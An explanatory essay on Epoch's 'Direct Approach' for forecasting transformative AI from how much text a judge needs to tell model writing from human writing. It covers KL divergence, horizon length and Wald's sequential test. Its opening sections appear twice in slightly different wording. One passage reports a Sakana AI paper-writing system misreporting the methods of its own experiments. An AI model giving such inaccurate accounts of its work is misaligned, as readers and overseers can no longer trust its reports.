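# The Direct Approach: forecasting transformative AI from how hard model text is to tell from human text

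## What the method estimates and what a reader needs to know first

The Direct Approach is a method for forecasting when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. TAI is AI that, if widely deployed, would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), of the research institute Epoch, introduced the method in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. It estimates how much computation would suffice to train TAI and when a developer will have that much available. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The largest training run at the time had used about 10^25 FLOP.

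A language model learns by predicting text, and researchers can forecast fairly well how its prediction error falls as training compute grows. From that error, they can work out how much of the model's writing a judge would have to read before reliably telling it from a human expert's. If that amount exceeds the length of a scientific paper, the judge will usually finish a paper still unsure who wrote it, and the method treats the model as good enough to do the work behind the paper. The compute needed to train such a model is a soft upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI, because it is probably enough and possibly far more than enough. Barnett's central estimate in early 2023 was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, using 2022 algorithms. Projections of spending, hardware and algorithms then convert the compute estimate into a date, and the median has ranged from 2029 in one version of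 the forecasting model to 2054 in another.

The method depends on the assumption that "indistinguishability implies competence", as Barnett and Besiroglu put it. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, gives the example of a code repository. If nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI wrote it, that should be sufficient evidence that the AI can program, though an AI could be able to program without passing this test.

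### Loss, entropy and KL divergence

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In a simplified example, only three tokens can follow "The cat sat on the". Human writers choose "mat" half the time, and "sofa" and "floor" a quarter of the time each. A model mistakenly swaps the frequencies of "mat" and "floor", giving "mat" a probability of one quarter and "floor" one half, with "sofa" still at one quarter.

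The surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave it, in units called nats. A token with probability 1 has zero surprise, and halving the probability adds 0.693 nats.

| Next word | Human frequency | Model's probability | Surprise for a perfect forecaster | Surprise for the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 1.386 | +0.693 |
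| sofa | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 |
| floor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.386 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| Average over human text | | | 1.040 | 1.213 | 0.173 |

The model's average surprise, 1.213 nats, is its cross-entropy loss, which training reduces. A forecaster who knew the human frequencies exactly would still average 1.040 nats, the entropy of the text, because writers vary. The remaining 0.173 nats is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the part of the loss that comes from the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the human frequencies.

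Why must the pieces add up? Write p for the human probability of a token and q for the model's. Then −log q = −log p + log(p/q), whatever the token. Averaging both sides over human text gives

H(p, q) = H(p) + D_KL(p‖q),

with the loss on the left, and the entropy and the KL divergence on the right.

The last column of the table can also be read as evidence about who wrote the text, and the method relies on this reading. Suppose a judge doesn't know whether a person or the model is writing. Human writers choose "mat" twice as often as the model does, so reading "mat" doubles the judge's odds that the author is human. Reading "floor" halves them, and reading "sofa" leaves them unchanged. Liu (2024) points out in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that the judge can work from these ratios without knowing the underlying probabilities. On a logarithmic scale, doubling the odds adds 0.693 and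 halving them subtracts it. The KL divergence is therefore also the average evidence per token that a piece of human text did not come from the model. The smaller it is, the more text the judge has to read to identify the author.

Nobody knows the human frequencies for real text, so nobody can compute the entropy directly. The method estimates it from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on, and so from its training compute. Researchers find such a law by training many models at different scales, recording each one's loss and fitting a curve. Barnett and Besiroglu use the law from a 2022 DeepMind experiment with more than 400 language models. It is usually called the Chinchilla law, after a model that DeepMind built to test it. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* describes the experiment in plain terms. As compute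 grows, the predicted loss drops quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a floor that it can't fall below with any amount of compute.

The Direct Approach assumes that this floor is the entropy of text and that everything above it is KL divergence. But the floor is the limit for one family of models, and models that can use only a limited stretch of earlier text may level off above the true entropy. Barnett accepted this when a reader raised it, but saw no fundamental problem as long as the family of models is broad enough.

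### Where the idea came from

Forecasters of transformative AI (TAI) had no obvious trend line to extend. Holden Karnofsky pointed out on the blog Cold Takes that "transformativeness", unlike world population, is not a number one can project forward. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), known as "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra considered extrapolating model performance directly but set the idea aside because it was unclear which measure to use. The report instead estimates training compute by comparison with biological quantities, such as the computation that a human brain performs.

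The loss itself was one candidate for the missing measure. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen (2020) had already asked what was left in the loss of the best language models. Branwen estimated human performance at about 0.7 bits per character (a bit is 0.693 nats) and the models' shortfall at more than 0.4. Early in training, a model reduces its loss by whole bits as it learns letter frequencies and spelling. Later gains are much smaller. A model that always picks the right pronoun for "Janelle" beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the mistake. Forgetting ten sentences later that a character has died raises the loss even less. On this view, a model must learn most of what people mean by reasoning to eliminate the last small part of the loss, and a model that did so could replace humans in any text-writing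 job. Branwen acknowledges that the essay offers no way to tell what a model can do before it reaches that point.

In 2021, Barnett tried to predict when models would reach the end point, using perplexity, the exponential of the loss. The toy model above has a perplexity of about 3.4, as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely words. Barnett collected record results on language-modelling benchmarks, converted them to entropies, fitted straight lines to them over time, and calculated when the lines would reach estimates of the entropy of English. Claude Shannon's work in the early 1950s had put that entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. With 0.6 as the target, one version of the regression gave a median date of June 2022 across the benchmarks and a mean of December 2024, though one benchmark didn't reach the target until 2034. Barnett concluded that a "human-level" language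 model would probably arrive in the mid-2020s.

By 2023 Barnett thought this had dismissed an important problem. The target was the entropy itself, which means a KL divergence of zero, and Barnett had already remarked in 2021 that a model at that level would technically be superhuman. Under a scaling law the problem is worse, because loss only approaches its floor and reaching it would take infinite compute. A straight line drawn through yearly records hides this because it eventually crosses any floor. Human-level performance has to come at a loss slightly above the entropy, and the Direct Approach is an attempt to estimate that gap.

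The Direct Approach replaces only half of Cotra's calculation. According to Epoch AI's guide to biological anchors, Cotra asks how much compute a transformative model needs and when someone can afford it. Barnett and Besiroglu ask the same two questions but answer the first differently. They object that Cotra's six anchors together spread the compute requirement over more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that forecasting models of this kind predict only human-level AI, with no earlier milestones to check them against. The second objection seems stronger to me.

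## What the method estimates and what a reader needs to know first

The Direct Approach is a method for forecasting when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. TAI is AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, of the research institute Epoch, introduced the method in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). It estimates how much computation would be enough to train TAI and when a developer will have that much available. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The largest training run at the time had used about 10^25 FLOP.

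A language model learns by predicting text, and researchers can forecast fairly well how its prediction error falls as training compute grows. From that error, they can work out how much of the model's writing a judge would have to read before reliably telling it from a human expert's. If that amount exceeds the length of a scientific paper, the judge will usually finish a paper still unsure who wrote it, and the method assumes the model is good enough to do the work behind the paper. The training compute needed to reach that point is a soft upper bound on the requirement for transformative AI, meaning it is probably enough and possibly far more than enough. Barnett's central estimate in early 2023 was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, using 2022 algorithms. Projections of spending, hardware and algorithms are then used to convert the compute estimate into a date. The median date has ranged from 2029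 in one version of the forecasting model to 2054 in another.

The method depends on the assumption that "indistinguishability implies competence", as Barnett and Besiroglu phrase it. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, gives the example of a code repository. If nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI wrote it, that should be enough evidence that the AI can program, though an AI could be able to program without passing this test.

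### Loss, entropy and KL divergence

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In a simplified example, only three tokens can follow "The cat sat on the". Human writers choose "mat" half the time, and "sofa" and "floor" a quarter of the time each. The model instead assigns a probability of one half to "floor" and one quarter each to "mat" and "sofa".

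The surprise of a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave it, measured in nats. A token given probability 1 has zero surprise, and each halving of the probability adds 0.693 nats.

| Next word | Human frequency | Model's probability | Surprise for a perfect forecaster | Surprise for the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 1.386 | +0.693 |
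| sofa | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 |
| floor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.386 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| Average over human text | | | 1.040 | 1.213 | 0.173 |

The model's average surprise, 1.213 nats, is its cross-entropy loss, which training reduces. A forecaster who knew the human frequencies exactly would still average 1.040 nats, the entropy of the text, because the writers themselves vary. The remaining 0.173 nats is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the part of the loss that comes from differences between the model's probabilities and the human frequencies.

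Why must the pieces add up? Write p for the human probability of a token and q for the model's. Then −log q = −log p + log(p/q), whatever the token. Averaging both sides over human text gives

H(p, q) = H(p) + D_KL(p‖q),

with the loss on the left, and the entropy and the KL divergence on the right.

The last column of the table can also be read as evidence about who wrote the text, and the method relies on this second reading. Suppose a judge doesn't know whether a person or the model is writing. Human writers choose "mat" twice as often as the model does, so on reading "mat" the judge doubles the odds that the author is human. On reading "floor" the judge halves them, and "sofa" leaves them unchanged. Liu (2024) points out in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that the judge needs only these ratios, not the underlying probabilities. On a natural logarithmic scale, doubling the odds adds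 0.693 and halving them subtracts 0.693. The KL divergence is therefore also the average evidence per token that a piece of human text did not come from the model. When it is small, the judge has to read a lot of text to tell who wrote it.

Nobody knows the human frequencies for real text, so nobody can compute the entropy directly. The method instead estimates it from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on, and so from its training compute. Researchers find such a law by training many models at different scales, recording each one's loss and fitting a curve. Barnett and Besiroglu use the law from a 2022 DeepMind experiment with more than 400 language models. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* describes the experiment in plain terms. People often call the law the Chinchilla law, after a model that DeepMind built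 to test it. As compute increases, the predicted loss drops quickly at first and then ever more slowly, towards a floor that no amount of compute removes.

The Direct Approach assumes that this floor is the entropy of text and that everything above it is KL divergence. But the floor is the limit for one family of models, and models that can use only a limited stretch of earlier text may level off above the true entropy. When a reader raised this objection, Barnett accepted it but saw no fundamental problem as long as the family of models is broad enough.

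### Where the idea came from

Forecasters like to extend trends, but there was no obvious trend to extend for TAI. Holden Karnofsky wrote on the blog Cold Takes that "transformativeness", unlike world population, isn't a number one can project forward. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually known as "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra considered extrapolating model performance directly but set the idea aside because it was unclear which measure of performance to use. The report instead estimates training compute by comparison with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs.

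One candidate for the missing measure was the loss itself. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen (2020) had already put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character (a bit is 0.693 nats) and the best language models' shortfall at more than 0.4. Early in training, a model reduces its loss by whole bits per character as it learns letter frequencies and spelling. Later reductions are much smaller. A model that always picks the right pronoun for "Janelle" beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the mistake. Forgetting that a character died ten sentences earlier adds even less to the loss. On this view, a model must learn most of what people mean by reasoning to eliminate the last small part of the loss, and a model that did so could replace humans in any text-writing job. Branwen did not claim to know what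 a model could do before reaching that point.

In 2021, Barnett tried to estimate when language models would reach the end point, using perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. The toy model above has a perplexity of about 3.4, as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely words. Barnett collected record results on language-modelling benchmarks, converted them to entropies, fitted straight lines to them over time, and found when the lines would reach estimates of the entropy of English. Claude Shannon had estimated in the early 1950s that this entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. With a target of 0.6, one version of the regression gave a median date of June 2022 across the benchmarks and a mean of December 2024, though the line for one benchmark didn't reach the target until 2034. Barnett concluded that a "human-level" language model would probably arrive in the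 mid-2020s.

By 2023 Barnett thought this had ignored an important problem. The target was the entropy itself, which means a KL divergence of zero, and Barnett had already remarked in 2021 that a model at that level would technically be superhuman. If loss follows a scaling law that approaches its floor but never reaches it, hitting that target would also take infinite compute. A straight line drawn through yearly records hides this because it eventually crosses the floor. Human-level performance must therefore come at a loss slightly above the entropy, and the Direct Approach is an attempt to estimate how far above.

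The Direct Approach replaces only half of Cotra's calculation. Cotra asks how much compute a transformative model needs and, separately, when someone can afford it, as Epoch AI explains in a guide to biological anchors. Barnett and Besiroglu keep that division but answer the first question differently. They complain that Cotra's six anchors spread the requirement over more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that models of this kind forecast only human-level AI, with no earlier milestones to check them against. The second complaint is stronger, because their own first distribution was also very wide. It put noticeable probability on amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing TAI.

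Both methods share the half that forecasts effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra underestimated its yearly growth. Replacing the anchors doesn't prevent that kind of error.

### The documents, and how far their authors trust them

Five things go by the name "the Direct Approach", and they don't all give the same numbers.

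- The report, *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, carries the date February 2023 and contains the derivations. Its authors went on revising it: the copy on Epoch's site cites a web page that they consulted on 25 April.
- Barnett's forum post of 10 February 2023 explains the method informally, and readers' objections follow with Barnett's replies.
- Epoch's blog post, "The Direct Approach", is a more readable account by the same two people, with a section of questions and answers. Liu jokes that the report is for citing and the blog post for reading.
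- A Python notebook calculates a distribution over compute and then over dates. Barnett kept changing its inputs as better estimates turned up.
- The interactive model, which Liu credits to David Atkinson, let visitors to Epoch's site set the inputs themselves.

The interactive model changed most. In July 2023 Epoch AI adjusted it to account for the method yielding an upper bound, and in August fixed a bug that had produced extremely low compute requirements in a few simulations. In October Epoch updated the estimates for investment and algorithmic progress. Until January 2024 the charts also assumed that TAI would arrive by 2100. In March 2024 Epoch turned off the model's interactivity. Convergence Analysis, a research group that ran both tools that spring, found that the notebook and the interactive model gave different results, and suspected that they used different inputs. A date attributed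 to "the Direct Approach" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

Barnett and Besiroglu call their estimate for transformative AI "highly speculative" and say that nobody had yet tested the method empirically. In the forum post, Barnett wrote that the most likely outcome was that the framework would end up useless for forecasting transformative AI. Barnett published it anyway, thinking the existing models were probably even worse. Barnett also agreed with a commenter that good machine reasoning might not transform science quickly, since science takes more than thinking well. Epoch warns that the interactive model's output does not represent its authors' all-things-considered views.

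### Telling texts apart is different from predicting them

Language models already predict text better than people do, so a common objection to the method is that they must have passed "human level" on this measure long ago. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, by Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, measured how often the first guess was correct in one experiment and perplexity in another. In both, humans did consistently worse than fairly small models such as GPT-2-large. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that current models are now so much better than human readers at predicting the next word that they have become less useful for explaining how people read.

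This is a problem for Branwen's figure of 0.7 bits, which is based on how well people predict text. It doesn't affect the Direct Approach, where people are writers and judges. A novelist may be bad at guessing the next word of someone else's novel and still remember which of their own characters have died. The method compares the model's text with human text and estimates how long a reader would need to notice the difference. A model can predict text better than any human and still make enough small mistakes in its own writing for a judge to notice within a page.

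### The steps, and a paper to try them on

Carrying out the method means working backwards from a length of text to an amount of compute, and then forwards to a year.

1. Choose a task whose automation would be transformative, and decide over what length of text the model must pass for a human expert.
2. Find the KL divergence per token at which an ideal judge, who knows both probability distributions exactly, would need that much text to decide.
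3. Adjust for human judges, who need more text than the ideal one and so let a less exact model pass.
4. Use the scaling law to find the training compute that brings the loss close enough to its floor.
5. Decide what the resulting figure bounds, given that TAI might arrive by a cheaper route.
6. Project spending, hardware and algorithms forward to the year in which that much effective compute becomes available.

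The worked example is a model that writes a typical scientific paper. Epoch AI chose science because it considers automated research the most likely way for software alone to become transformative. It bases the paper's length on a survey of 120 million papers, which found an average of 8.4 pages in 2014. At 500 words a page, that is 4,200 words, or 5,600 tokens.

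## Choosing the task and the length of text

The figure of 5,600 tokens comes from choosing scientific research as the task to automate and a single paper as the length of text that a model must be able to write without an expert telling it from human text. The choice of length needs more care, because a longer text requires a more accurate model and therefore more training compute.

Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average number of samples (tokens, for text) that a given judge needs to reliably tell its work from a human expert's. An experimenter could in principle measure this. The horizon length, k, is the k-performance that a forecaster decides is good enough. Because it is a judgment, nobody can measure it, and Barnett and Besiroglu suspect that it is an even larger source of uncertainty than the scaling law.

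### Why scientific research, and why a paper

Epoch AI considers research a transformative task because it expects that automating it cheaply would significantly speed up economic growth. In the forum post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), Barnett reduces research to writing high-quality papers, while granting that it also involves proposing hypotheses, devising experiments and collecting data. Barnett argues that if experts judge a model's papers to be good, and the papers are neither fraudulent nor p-hacked (p-hacking means trying analyses until one looks statistically significant), then whatever produced them presumably performs every essential step of science. Convergence Analysis adds that Epoch regards writing papers as the "hardest bottleneck" in research, so a model that can do it should be able to do the rest.

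A lot depends on "neither fraudulent", because a reader can't tell from the text alone whether anyone ran the experiment. The Bullshit Machines, a website critical of AI hype, gives the example of a paper-writing system from Sakana AI that misreported the methods of its own experiments in ways that are hard to catch without knowing the field. Barnett and Besiroglu's definition addresses this by allowing the judge any tools and unlimited time. A judge who reruns the analysis will catch a model that made up its data. But rerunning an analysis is quite different from reading, so a forecaster who chooses k with that judge in mind shouldn't switch to a judge who only reads when estimating how quickly people spot machine text.

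The chosen task doesn't have to be science. The research group Forethought looks at AI research, and finds that the first systems able to automate it fully could perhaps produce far better ones within months, even without more computing power. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* proposes judging timelines by AI's effects on the world and treats the automation of labour as the main force behind AI's development. Barnett has since moved towards this view. He and Ege Erdil argue that automating ordinary jobs across the economy will matter more than automating research.

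If that is right, the Direct Approach has a problem, because "labour" has no typical length in tokens, whereas science ends in a document whose length has been counted. Epoch now also tests models directly on work. *Our latest work* (November 2026) reports that Epoch gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work, and that none met its standard for an employee. An employer can apply such a standard without asking whether the output looks human, but the standard doesn't give a value for k.

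### From 5,600 tokens to a distribution

The count of 5,600 tokens comes from a footnote on Epoch AI's page for the interactive model. The footnote misstates the conversion rate as "0.75 tokens/word", which would turn the paper's 4,200 words into 3,150 tokens. The total is 5,600 only at 0.75 words per token.

Barnett's post gives a looser range of 3,000 to 10,000 words for an average paper, or 4,000 to about 13,300 tokens. The anchor is towards the low end of this range.

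Both versions of the model use a lognormal distribution for k, in which the logarithm of k follows a bell curve, instead of the single value 5,600. The report gives a 15th percentile of 3,129 tokens and an 85th percentile of 141,714, while the interactive model has an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000. These ranges describe almost exactly the same curve. The median of a lognormal distribution is the geometric mean of any two percentiles equally far from the middle, and √(3,129 × 141,714) and √(2,000 × 222,000) are both about 21,000.

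| Position in the distribution | k in tokens | Equivalent in average papers |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2,000 | 0.4 |
| 15th percentile | 3,129 | 0.6 |
| About the 24th percentile | 5,600 | 1 |
| Median | 21,000 | 3.8 |
| 85th percentile | 141,714 | 25 |
| 90th percentile | 222,000 | 40 |

Epoch puts about three quarters of the probability above the length of a typical paper, even though it describes the distribution as anchored to that length. A forecaster who plugs in 5,600 and calls the result "the Direct Approach" is therefore using a much easier test than Epoch's typical one.

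Barnett and Besiroglu got these numbers by averaging estimates from their colleagues at Epoch. They used either an arithmetic or a geometric mean, "depending on whichever we thought was more appropriate". The choice matters when estimates are this spread out. If one colleague answered 5,000 tokens and another 500,000, the arithmetic mean would be 252,500 and the geometric mean 50,000. Sempere didn't find the forecasts particularly objectionable, but had not had time to examine them carefully, and remarked that commissioning more would not be difficult. That seems fair, since a poll of colleagues at one institute is a reasonable placeholder. Its most trustworthy feature is probably the width of the interval, whose upper end is 111 times its lower end.

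The worked example keeps k at 5,600 tokens because a single paper is easy to picture. Its results will therefore be lower than those from Epoch's median.

### What an average of k tokens means

Barnett and Besiroglu explain the idea with chess. Suppose a program has a k-performance of 250 relative to a grandmaster, with each move counting as one sample. On average, the grandmaster has to watch 250 moves before reliably telling the program's play from another grandmaster's. The vast majority of games end sooner, so the grandmaster will probably still be unsure at the end of any one game. They conclude that the program plays about as well as a grandmaster, or possibly better. If they knew how much compute it takes to reach a k-performance of 250, they would have an upper bound on the compute needed for a grandmaster-level program.

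The example also shows why k should be longer than the text or game being judged. Because k is an average, the judge will sometimes decide much earlier. Suppose the program plays exactly like a human grandmaster except that, once in every 250 moves on average, it makes a blunder no grandmaster would make, and the judge recognises it at once. If it makes 40 moves in a game, its chance of avoiding such a blunder is (249/250)^40, or about 85%. It would play most games like a grandmaster but blunder in about 15% of them.

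By the same reasoning, a model with a k-performance of exactly 5,600 tokens, the length of a paper, makes one such blunder per paper on average. The chance that a given paper contains none is e^(−1), or 37%, so the judge catches nearly two papers out of three. At Epoch's median of 21,000 tokens, 77% pass undetected. For nine papers in ten to pass, k has to be about 53,000 tokens, the length of nine and a half papers. Other patterns of error would give other percentages, but a k equal to one document's length is still a weak standard for "indistinguishable over a document", which is a good reason to prefer the upper part of Epoch's range.

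Others have asked for more than one paper on different grounds. In Sempere's restatement of the test, the judge needs "multiple papers" to tell the model from a talented scientist. Convergence Analysis suggests that a model should perhaps have to fool the judge over a larger body of literature to count as indistinguishable, and found that multiplying k by ten delays the forecast by decades. The number of papers matters because a scientist's papers build on each other, while a model could write fifty that are each plausible but don't form a research programme. Whether that disqualifies the model depends on whether the forecaster wants to predict when a machine can finish a single project or when it can sustain a research career.

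### Research is longer than its paper

The most damaging objection to the anchor is that a paper is a short record of a long process. Months of work go into 5,600 tokens, and most of that work doesn't appear in them, such as hypotheses that nobody pursued, an experiment that failed for a mundane reason, or the decision to start over. A reader of Barnett's post made the same point about equations. An equation that describes reality may be only a few symbols long, but whoever finds it has to keep far more than that in mind, so its length is a poor guide to the horizon needed to produce it.

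Barnett's own definition partly solves this problem. It sets the horizon at the length over which "the most complex reasoning" in the task emerges, and the length of a paper is only a guess at that. For the equation, the horizon would naturally be the length of the derivation, including the wrong turns. In reply to a different objection, that significant new papers go beyond anything in the training data, Barnett wrote that the aim was to measure "the hardness of training a model to think reliably over long sequences". If so, the length of a paper is a proxy for the length of the thinking behind it, and probably an underestimate. A researcher who works on a paper for 125 days and writes 500 words of notes a day would produce about 83,000 tokens of notes, roughly the length of 15 papers. That is well above the anchor but comfortably inside Epoch's interval.

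Publishing custom also partly determines how much of the scientific process reaches the page. Requarth (2026) notes in *The next unit of science* that the treatise came before the scientific paper. Kepler's *Astronomia Nova* includes ten years of astronomical observations, philosophical justifications, false starts and disagreements over method. A forecaster who took the treatise as the unit of science would choose a far larger k than one who took the modern paper, even if both agreed on how hard science is.

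Another reader thought the test was too hard, arguing that people need six or seven orders of magnitude more time than a model to produce a paper, and that a model that could do it at its usual speed would be "ridiculously overpowered". The gap is probably smaller. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes 5,600 tokens in under two minutes, while 125 working days of eight hours come to 3.6 million seconds, about 32,000 times as long. The objection still holds, though, because a model that writes a sound paper straight through, with no notes or drafts, does something no scientist does. Current models usually write out pages of reasoning before they answer, which makes the task easier but makes it less clear whether those pages should count toward k.

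A third line of criticism is that science depends on experiments. Scientists spend heavily on equipment because they can't settle whether an idea is true by reading alone. Barnett accepted this point and narrowed the claim, saying that the method is mainly meant to predict when language models will reason reliably at a human level over long stretches. Barnett had implicitly assumed that transformative AI would follow, but had not defended that assumption and also found it questionable. Under the narrower claim, k = 5,600 helps estimate when a model can think through a paper's worth of argument. A forecaster who wants a date for the transformation of science must also estimate how long laboratories, trials and instruments will take to catch up. Barnett suggested getting that estimate from a broader model of the economy, but had not yet connected the method to such a model.

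### Three quantities called a horizon

Forecasters use "horizon" to mean at least three different things, and a number for one is meaningless when applied to another. Two of these meanings occur in models that people often read together, Cotra's biological anchors and the Direct Approach. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, for example, describes both.

Cotra's effective horizon length is the average amount of data needed during training to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse at its task. Cotra measures it in subjective seconds, each being the amount of experience a person would get through in a second, and considers values from about one second to many years. Predicting the next word has a very short effective horizon because every word provides feedback on the model's prediction. Running a company has a long one because the results of a decision may take years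 to appear.

The time horizons published by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measure performance. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length, in minutes or hours of human work, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

| Quantity | Unit | What it describes | What a larger value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon length k in the Direct Approach | Tokens | Text that a judge must read, on average, before identifying the model | The model must match human writing more closely, which takes more compute |
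| Cotra's effective horizon length | Subjective seconds | Data needed to tell whether a change to the model helped | Each useful lesson costs more data, and training compute rises in proportion |
| METR's time horizon | Human working time | Length of task that an agent completes half the time | The agent is more capable |

A single research project can have a text length, a task length and an effective horizon, and none of these can be converted into the others. The paper is 5,600 tokens long. The work behind it took 1,000 hours, which would be its length on METR's scale. A language model that learns from the finished paper gets feedback at every token, so the effective horizon of its training is about a second. The text length, k, also shouldn't be read as a reading time. A person can read the paper's 4,200 words in about 17 minutes, but a model that passes for a scientist over that length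 has done more than match a person on a 17-minute task.

### Choosing k for another task

The method can also be applied to tasks outside science. Barnett and Besiroglu mention code bases like those on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and require the code to resemble human work in every relevant respect, including whether it compiles into a working program. To set k for such a task, a forecaster can start with the smallest piece of work that a client or colleague would accept as complete and measure its length in tokens. The forecaster can then consider how much work goes into the piece without appearing in it, and what share of such pieces has to get past the judge. The task description should include the judge's tools from the start.

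For code, the first of these steps matters most. If the task is to write a whole project from scratch, and the project has 20,000 lines at ten tokens each, a sensible starting length is 200,000 tokens. Most programmers, however, spend their time changing existing software, and a typical change might be 200 lines, or 2,000 tokens. The existing code is then input to the model and doesn't count towards k. The two lengths differ by a factor of 100, nearly the full width of Epoch's interval, and both tasks are reasonable interpretations of "automate programming".

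A legal brief is a simpler case. Federal appeals courts in the United States generally limit a party's main brief to 13,000 words, or about 17,300 tokens. If nine in ten briefs have to pass, and errors are rare but obvious as in the chess example, k should be about nine and a half times that length, or 165,000 tokens. The judge should be a lawyer who can look up the cases. Otherwise, a brief full of invented precedents might pass, and the forecaster would only be predicting when a machine can imitate the style of lawyers.

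Barnett and Besiroglu also propose calibrating k on games that machines have already mastered. One would pick a k for tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, use the method to calculate how much compute is sufficient, and compare that with the compute developers actually needed. This is a good check, but it can only detect a k that is too small. Because the method gives an upper bound, a result below the compute actually needed would show that k is too small. A k that is far too large only makes the bound looser, so the comparison can't rule it out.

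Several signs suggest that a choice of k has gone wrong:

- The number would change if a journal or court changed its page limit, though the work would be just as hard.
- People in the field wouldn't accept the text as evidence of the skill. A surgeon's written report of an operation is a clear case, since a model could imitate it perfectly and never hold a scalpel.
- k is shorter than the document itself. At Epoch's 10th percentile of 2,000 tokens, the judge typically identifies the author about a third of the way through a paper. That could be enough if the hard reasoning comes in short stretches, but the forecaster then has to argue that it does.
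- Existing models already reach the chosen k with the intended judge, and nobody has been able to hand the job over to them.
- The forecaster has only one value in mind. Given how far apart Epoch's own staff were, anyone who can't say what would justify a k ten times larger probably hasn't thought about the task for long enough.

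## Finding how close to human text the model must be for an ideal judge

The ideal judge knows the probability distributions of human and model text exactly. Barnett and Besiroglu describe this judge with the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. They use it to find the KL divergence at which the judge would read 5,600 tokens, the length of the horizon, on average before deciding who wrote the text. For a typical paper, this divergence is about 0.0003 nats per token. The Chinchilla law puts the floor on loss at 1.69 nats per token, so the model's loss has to come within 0.02% of that floor.

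### How the evidence adds up

The judge starts with even odds that a human expert or the model wrote the text. For each token x, the judge adds ln(p(x)/q(x)) to a running total, where p is the human probability and q is the model's. A positive total favours the human and a negative one favours the model. The judge stops once it reaches a chosen confidence, γ, in either hypothesis. At 90% confidence the odds are 9 to 1, so the judge stops when the total reaches plus or minus ln 9, or 2.197 nats.

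The even start matters because a judge who began 99% sure that the author was human would already exceed the 90% standard and would stop before reading anything.

The toy model from the first section illustrates the test. Suppose a human author completes "The cat sat on the" many times, choosing independently each time. As before, each "mat" adds 0.693 and each "floor" subtracts it.

| Word number | Word | Running total (nats) | Odds for a human author | Judge's confidence |
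|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mat | 0.693 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | floor | 0 | even | 50% |
| 3 | sofa | 0 | even | 50% |
| 4 | mat | 0.693 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 5 | mat | 1.386 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 6 | floor | 0.693 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 7 | mat | 1.386 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 8 | sofa | 1.386 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 9 | mat | 2.079 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 10 | floor | 1.386 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 11 | mat | 2.079 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
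| 12 | sofa | 2.079 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 13 | mat | 2.773 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

On average the total rises by the KL divergence, 0.173 nats a word, but single words move it up or down by four times that. The total follows a random walk with drift, so, as Liu points out, a judge can't predict the verdict by extending a straight line from a few words.

### From a confidence level to a number of tokens

To find how long the walk lasts on average, we write b for the boundary, ln(γ/(1−γ)), and assume for now that the judge stops almost exactly on it.

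At 90% confidence, any text that brings the judge to the upper boundary is nine times as likely to come from the human as from the model. The chance of a correct verdict on human text is therefore nine times the chance of a wrong verdict on model text. The same holds with human and model swapped, so the judge must be right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time on both kinds of text. In general, at confidence γ, the judge is right with probability γ. On human text, the total when the judge stops is b with probability γ and −b with probability 1−γ, so its average is (2γ−1)b.

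The number of tokens read, N, is itself random and depends on what the tokens were, so it isn't obvious that one can divide this average by the drift. Wald's identity permits it. If every token contributes the same evidence on average, and the judge decides when to stop using only the tokens already read, the average total equals the average number of tokens multiplied by the average evidence per token. Therefore

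E[N] ≈ (2γ−1) · ln(γ/(1−γ)) / D,

where D is the KL divergence per token. At 90% confidence the numerator is 0.8 × 2.197 = 1.76.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, when samples are independent, no test with error rates as low uses fewer samples on average, so the judge is ideal in that sense too.

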